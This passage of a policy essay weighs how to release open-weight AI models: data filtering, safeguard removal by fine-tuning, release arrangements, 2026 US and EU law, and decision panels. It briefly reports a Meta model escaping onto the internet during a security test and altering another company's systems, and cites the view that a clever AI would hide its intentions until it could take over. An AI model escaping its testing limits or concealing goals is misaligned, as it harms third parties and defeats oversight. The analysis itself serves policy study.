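A developer might avoid some of these difficulties by publishing a model that never learned the most dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training text and training models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models did much worse than models trained on unfiltered text on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but no worse on unrelated tasks.

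O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning.

Filtering training data lasts longer because it leaves less for an attacker to recover. A model that refuses to discuss a virus may still have learned about it, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it, which requires good material and more computing power. Developers have also tried to remove knowledge from finished models, a method called unlearning, but Concordia AI and Z.ai cite a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples reversed it.

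The most important limitation in *Deep Ignorance* is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A person who found the right scientific papers could include them in a request and ask the model to explain them. Filtering would help most against someone who didn't know what to look for.

The results also might not apply to much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a model of that size might be able to work out some of the missing biology from ordinary science. Thinking Machines takes this possibility seriously. No one can yet reliably tell which documents give a model which abilities.

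Filtering will probably work less well for hacking than for biology. Much dangerous biology depends on particular experimental results, but a model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw may also understand how to exploit it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, and a developer can at least avoid doing that.

Removing knowledge about viruses also makes a model less useful to people developing vaccines. The developer could keep an unfiltered version on its own computers for vetted biologists. Researchers are trying to confine selected abilities to a separate part of the model, which the developer could remove before publishing the rest, but they have only done this on a small scale.

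Outsiders could inspect the entire published model and try to extract dangerous knowledge from it. To check the filter directly, they would need to see the documents it removed, which the developer would have good reason to show only to selected auditors.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can inspect | What it spreads | Who decides | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Outputs, and how training changes them | Use and adaptation, but no copies of the model | The developer | Yes, by closing accounts |
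| Early access for defenders | Little about the model itself | Use by selected organisations | The developer | Yes, apart from what they have already learned |
| Downloads for credentialed researchers | Everything in the weights | Copies among selected people | The developer, following common standards | Only if nobody has leaked a copy |
| The zones of Concordia AI and Z.ai | Everything in the weights if green; hosted or selected access if yellow | Copies to everyone if green; limited use if yellow | The developer | Only before publication |
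| Scheduled release of older models | Everything in the published version | Copies to everyone, after a delay | Independent evaluators, under a bargain with the government | No |
| Filtered open weights | Everything in the published version | Copies to everyone, without some dangerous knowledge | The developer | No |

### Pursuing each aim of openness separately

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues asked what people hope to achieve by publishing a model, then looked for another way to achieve each aim. Publication lets outsiders scrutinise a model, speeds up progress and spreads control over AI. A developer could instead allow scrutiny by giving researchers structured access and rewarding people who find flaws. It could speed up useful research by funding it and supplying computing power. Sharing profits and letting the public take part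 in decisions could spread some of the control.

Seger and colleagues thought publishing most software and AI had done much more good than harm. They proposed these substitutes for the few models that might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

The substitutes for releasing weights vary in quality. Inspectors can already do a good deal without holding the weights, and secure enclaves may let them do more. The control that people gain from having their own copies is much harder to replace. The substitutes also need money and staff every year, while publication happens once and costs little. A developer that withholds its weights on these grounds should therefore provide the substitutes, not just point out that they are possible.

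### Would open models always be behind?

In August 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5. Meta, which had long published its best models, had begun citing new safety concerns as a reason to withhold future ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that companies were settling on publishing their second-best models and selling access to their best.

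The objection is that people always know least about the newest models. If uncertainty is reason enough to keep weights private, that reason will apply to every leading model, and everyone else will have to rent the best AI from a few companies. Legal uncertainty makes this worse. A closed developer can show a court that it monitors its customers and blocks suspicious ones, while an open-weight developer may not know what it must do to avoid liability.

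The AI Frontiers article would allow publication by default. Governments could restrict a model only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk that they couldn't reduce more cheaply in another way, such as by repairing vulnerable software or controlling the supply of materials for weapons. The article would also accept a law requiring leading developers to get independent tests, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and explain in writing why they decided to publish. It therefore agrees with Özcan and colleagues about testing but disagrees with them about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive.

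The objection is strongest against a rule that ties open models to closed ones, such as a requirement to stay six months behind, because it would keep open models behind however harmless they were. Under a rule about specific dangers, a company could publish the best translator or mathematics tutor in the world as long as the model couldn't help anyone make a virus.

But this works only if developers can separate general ability from dangerous ability. If they can't, open-weight models will eventually reach a level beyond which nobody may publish, while closed models keep improving. The gap between them could then grow from months to many years. Filtering might prevent this. Better defences might too, by letting society tolerate more capable open models. A government that limits releases therefore has good reason to fund research on both.

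### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers from most of the technical documentation required for closed models if they publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, along with information about its design and use. They still have to comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Kimi K3's licence might not qualify, because it requires some companies to negotiate a separate agreement before using the model commercially.

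The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model may pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that the accompanying code of practice concentrates on precautions before release because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models afterwards. The Commission may ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but this achieves little once people have downloaded the weights. Someone who changes a published model enough can become legally responsible for the result.

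In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary programme that lets companies give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished the details in early August but didn't publish them. Officials told American companies at a private meeting on 4 August that the programme wouldn't test Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

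In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) understands the exemption to cover American open-weight models too, and thinks it is a mistake. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse the new model from tests that would be required for the old one. He is right, and if anything the government has more reason to test the new model, because nobody will be able to withdraw it once its weights are published.

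Developers can test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. Critics of testing say that checking safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, but testing the model without them answers the objection better.

MacCarthy would ban models that fail. He argues that American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so criminals would have to look for the weights in less convenient places. A ban wouldn't stop people determined to misuse a model who could find a copy abroad, so he wants an agreement with China.

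Congress has considered many bills but hasn't passed one that settles the matter. The main ones would affect open weights in very different ways:

| Proposal | What it would do | What it could mean for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Make leading developers publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside reviews; let the commerce secretary suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Review and perhaps suspension before publication, if it covers open weights |
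| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers of advanced systems keep a way to shut them down | Very hard to comply with after publication |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause the most advanced development, then require federal approval before deployment | Permission before release, if publishing counts as deployment |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promote American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries | Encouragement for American releases |

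WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the shutdown bill and the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains the act's other duties, and Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* covers the approval scheme. In early September, Congress advanced the bill to promote American open models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* argues that this bill applies a double standard.

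In November, two Republican committee chairmen recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The ban would limit who could use the models but not who could publish them.

The bills' prospects changed in November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

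### Who should decide?

Under most of the intermediate proposals, and under current American law, the developer decides whether to release a model. This is a problem even if developers are careful. In the earlier example, ten developers each had a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous model as safe, which made a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them would release it.

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, and argued that people in this position should sometimes hold back even when their own judgement favours acting.

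A different decision rule would change the odds. Suppose each developer also has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a safe model as dangerous, and that all the mistakes are independent:

| Who can approve a release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of withholding a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 65% | Almost none |
| A single gatekeeper | 10% | 10% |
| At least six of the ten | About 0.015% | About 0.16% |
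| All ten together | Almost none | 65% |

Requiring everybody to agree reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic member then decides. A single gatekeeper is less likely to release a model wrongly than a group in which any member can release it, and less likely to withhold one wrongly than a group that must agree unanimously. A majority vote is much less likely than a single gatekeeper to make either mistake.

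The majority's advantage depends on panel members making different mistakes. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the panel would be little better than one person. Members should therefore use different tests, and some should know the relevant danger well. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biology, one from America's National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. The reports examined different kinds of AI, and RAND's was much more urgent. A panel that had read only one of them could easily have set the wrong threshold.

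The sums also don't account for dishonesty. A gatekeeper may understand a model perfectly and still make the wrong decision because he wants to punish a critic, protect a favoured company or keep a powerful model for his own government. Developers have interests too, but there are many developers and their interests differ. A government that controls every release could do more damage than one bad developer, at least where the models aren't very dangerous.

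Some American proposals try to divide the power to block a model. Senators have discussed letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی* describes a bill under which independent evaluators would report an immediate danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a judge to stop the model, but couldn't stop it alone. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten either more than a billion dollars in damage or the death or injury of more than 50 people.

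This division protects well against officials who abuse their power. But the word "imminent" suits closed models better than open ones. A judge can stop a closed model when an attack is close. With an open-weight model, the last useful moment to act is before publication, when the attack may still be months away and nobody knows who will carry it out. A law covering open weights would need to let the judge consider that nobody can undo the release.

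No panel or judge in one country can control developers everywhere. Özcan and colleagues want the world's AI safety institutes to agree on common standards, although the institutes have different priorities. Agreeing on a short list of the worst dangers would be easier than agreeing on every model, and it would leave developers to decide on ordinary releases.

### Waiting for the first harm

Scott Alexander would wait for the first small attacks before restricting open weights, because he expects governments to react strongly to those attacks. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that campaigners have limited influence and should use it for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

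He thinks an AI takeover is such a case, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't think hacking is, because he expects a ban after billions of dollars in damage, long before the internet collapses. He is more worried about biology, but notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists as bioterrorism is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would serve as a warning.

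Alexander concedes that attacks may be too rare for this to work. Suppose AI doubles the deadliness of an attack every four months. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times takes about nine doublings, or three years. If there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack in any year, the chance of no warning during those three years is

0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

He answers that AI would also make attacks more common. If the yearly chance rose to 60 per cent, the chance of no warning would fall to 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much his case depends on attackers making an early, clumsy attempt that people notice and connect with AI. The low median is not very reassuring either, because one successful attack with a contagious virus could kill more people than all the failed attacks combined.

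Alexander is also advising campaigners on where to direct their effort, not developers on what they may do. Even if a campaigner reasonably decides that she would lose a fight over open weights, a developer whose tests show that its model would help people make a virus can't reasonably publish it so that governments will learn from the first attack.

### One model at three levels of capability

To see how these positions differ, suppose a company in Lyon has trained a new general-purpose model and wants to publish the weights. Before deciding, it removes the model's refusals and has outside experts test the modified model.

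Suppose first that the model writes good French, helps with ordinary programming, and does no better on weapons and hacking tests than models anyone can already download. Almost everyone would let the company publish it. Concordia AI and Z.ai would put the model in the green zone, Özcan and colleagues would leave it open, and Thinking Machines used a similar comparison to justify releasing Inkling. They would ask the company to test the model first, which it has done. European law would require the company to provide some information about the training data, and more if the model counted as a systemic risk. Keeping the weights private would deprive scientists and small companies of a useful model for very little gain in safety.

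Now suppose the model can turn a newly published software fix into a working attack within an hour, for a few dollars, and no open-weight model comes close. The positions differ on this case. Thinking Machines would probably give defenders early access and let other customers fine-tune the model on the company's computers. Özcan and colleagues might let credentialed researchers download it or work in a sandbox. Concordia AI and Z.ai would treat it as yellow, or as red if it crossed one of their lines for hacking. The Manhattan Institute's independent evaluators would presumably fail it for now. AI Frontiers would ask whether faster updates could reduce the danger before anyone restricted the model. Alexander would expect a ban to follow the first serious attacks.

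The company should wait if defenders are using the time. It could set a date to test again, perhaps in three months, and publish a list of what has to improve first, such as how quickly browser makers deliver their fixes. If another developer released an equally capable model in the meantime, the company would have much less reason to keep waiting. If nothing had improved after a year because nobody was working on it, critics could fairly say that the company was using safety as an excuse. Current American rules would let a company in California publish the same model without showing it to anyone first.

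Finally, suppose that people with no laboratory training used the model in a controlled trial, and most completed the main steps towards making a dangerous virus, working with harmless substitutes. Concordia AI and Z.ai would suspend the release. Özcan and colleagues accept that such a model may never be open, and the Manhattan Institute's schedule wouldn't allow its release either, because the model would fail its evaluation however old it was. Even AI Frontiers allows restrictions when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk and no less burdensome remedy, and this trial would be much stronger evidence than the projections it criticises. The only approach that would still favour publication is waiting for the first harm, which might be a pandemic.

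The company could still let inspectors examine the model on its own computers, under rules that stopped it from choosing only friendly inspectors, and give vaccine researchers supervised access. It could also train a second model without the dangerous biology and have the experts attack it by fine-tuning it and giving it the missing papers. If the second model did no better than those already available, the company could publish the second model's weights and keep the original private.
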